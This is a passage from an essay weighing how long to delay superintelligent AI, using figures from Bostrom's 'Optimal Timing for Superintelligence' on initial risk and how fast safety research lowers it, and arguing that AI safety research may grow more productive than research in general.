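Stagnation could weaken the case for delay, because if human researchers achieve less and less, a few more years of safety research may not make AI much safer. For an initial risk of 50 percent, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the best delay at 9.4 years if safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, but at zero if it cuts the risk by only 1 percent a year. The best delay is also short, at 1.7 years, if the risk falls by 90 percent a year, because the work is soon done.

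Someone who is pessimistic about research has a reason not to delay AI, but also has less reason to believe that companies will solve the safety problem on their current schedule. They should therefore assume a higher initial risk. In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 99 percent and safety work doesn't reduce it, the best choice is never to launch.

Supporters of delay can be inconsistent too. Someone who expects human researchers to solve a very hard safety problem within ten years should be reluctant to say that humans can't cure diseases without AI. Supporters also can't dismiss population decline as too slow to matter if they expect the safety problem to take fifty years or more.

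We can reasonably be more hopeful, though, about AI safety than about research in general. The field is small enough that it could grow tenfold by recruiting from other fields, even while the world's population shrank. It is also young, and young fields can become more productive before they become less so. Productivity in cancer research, for example, rose until the mid-1980s. Researchers can also use existing AI for safety work during a delay, as they can for medicine.
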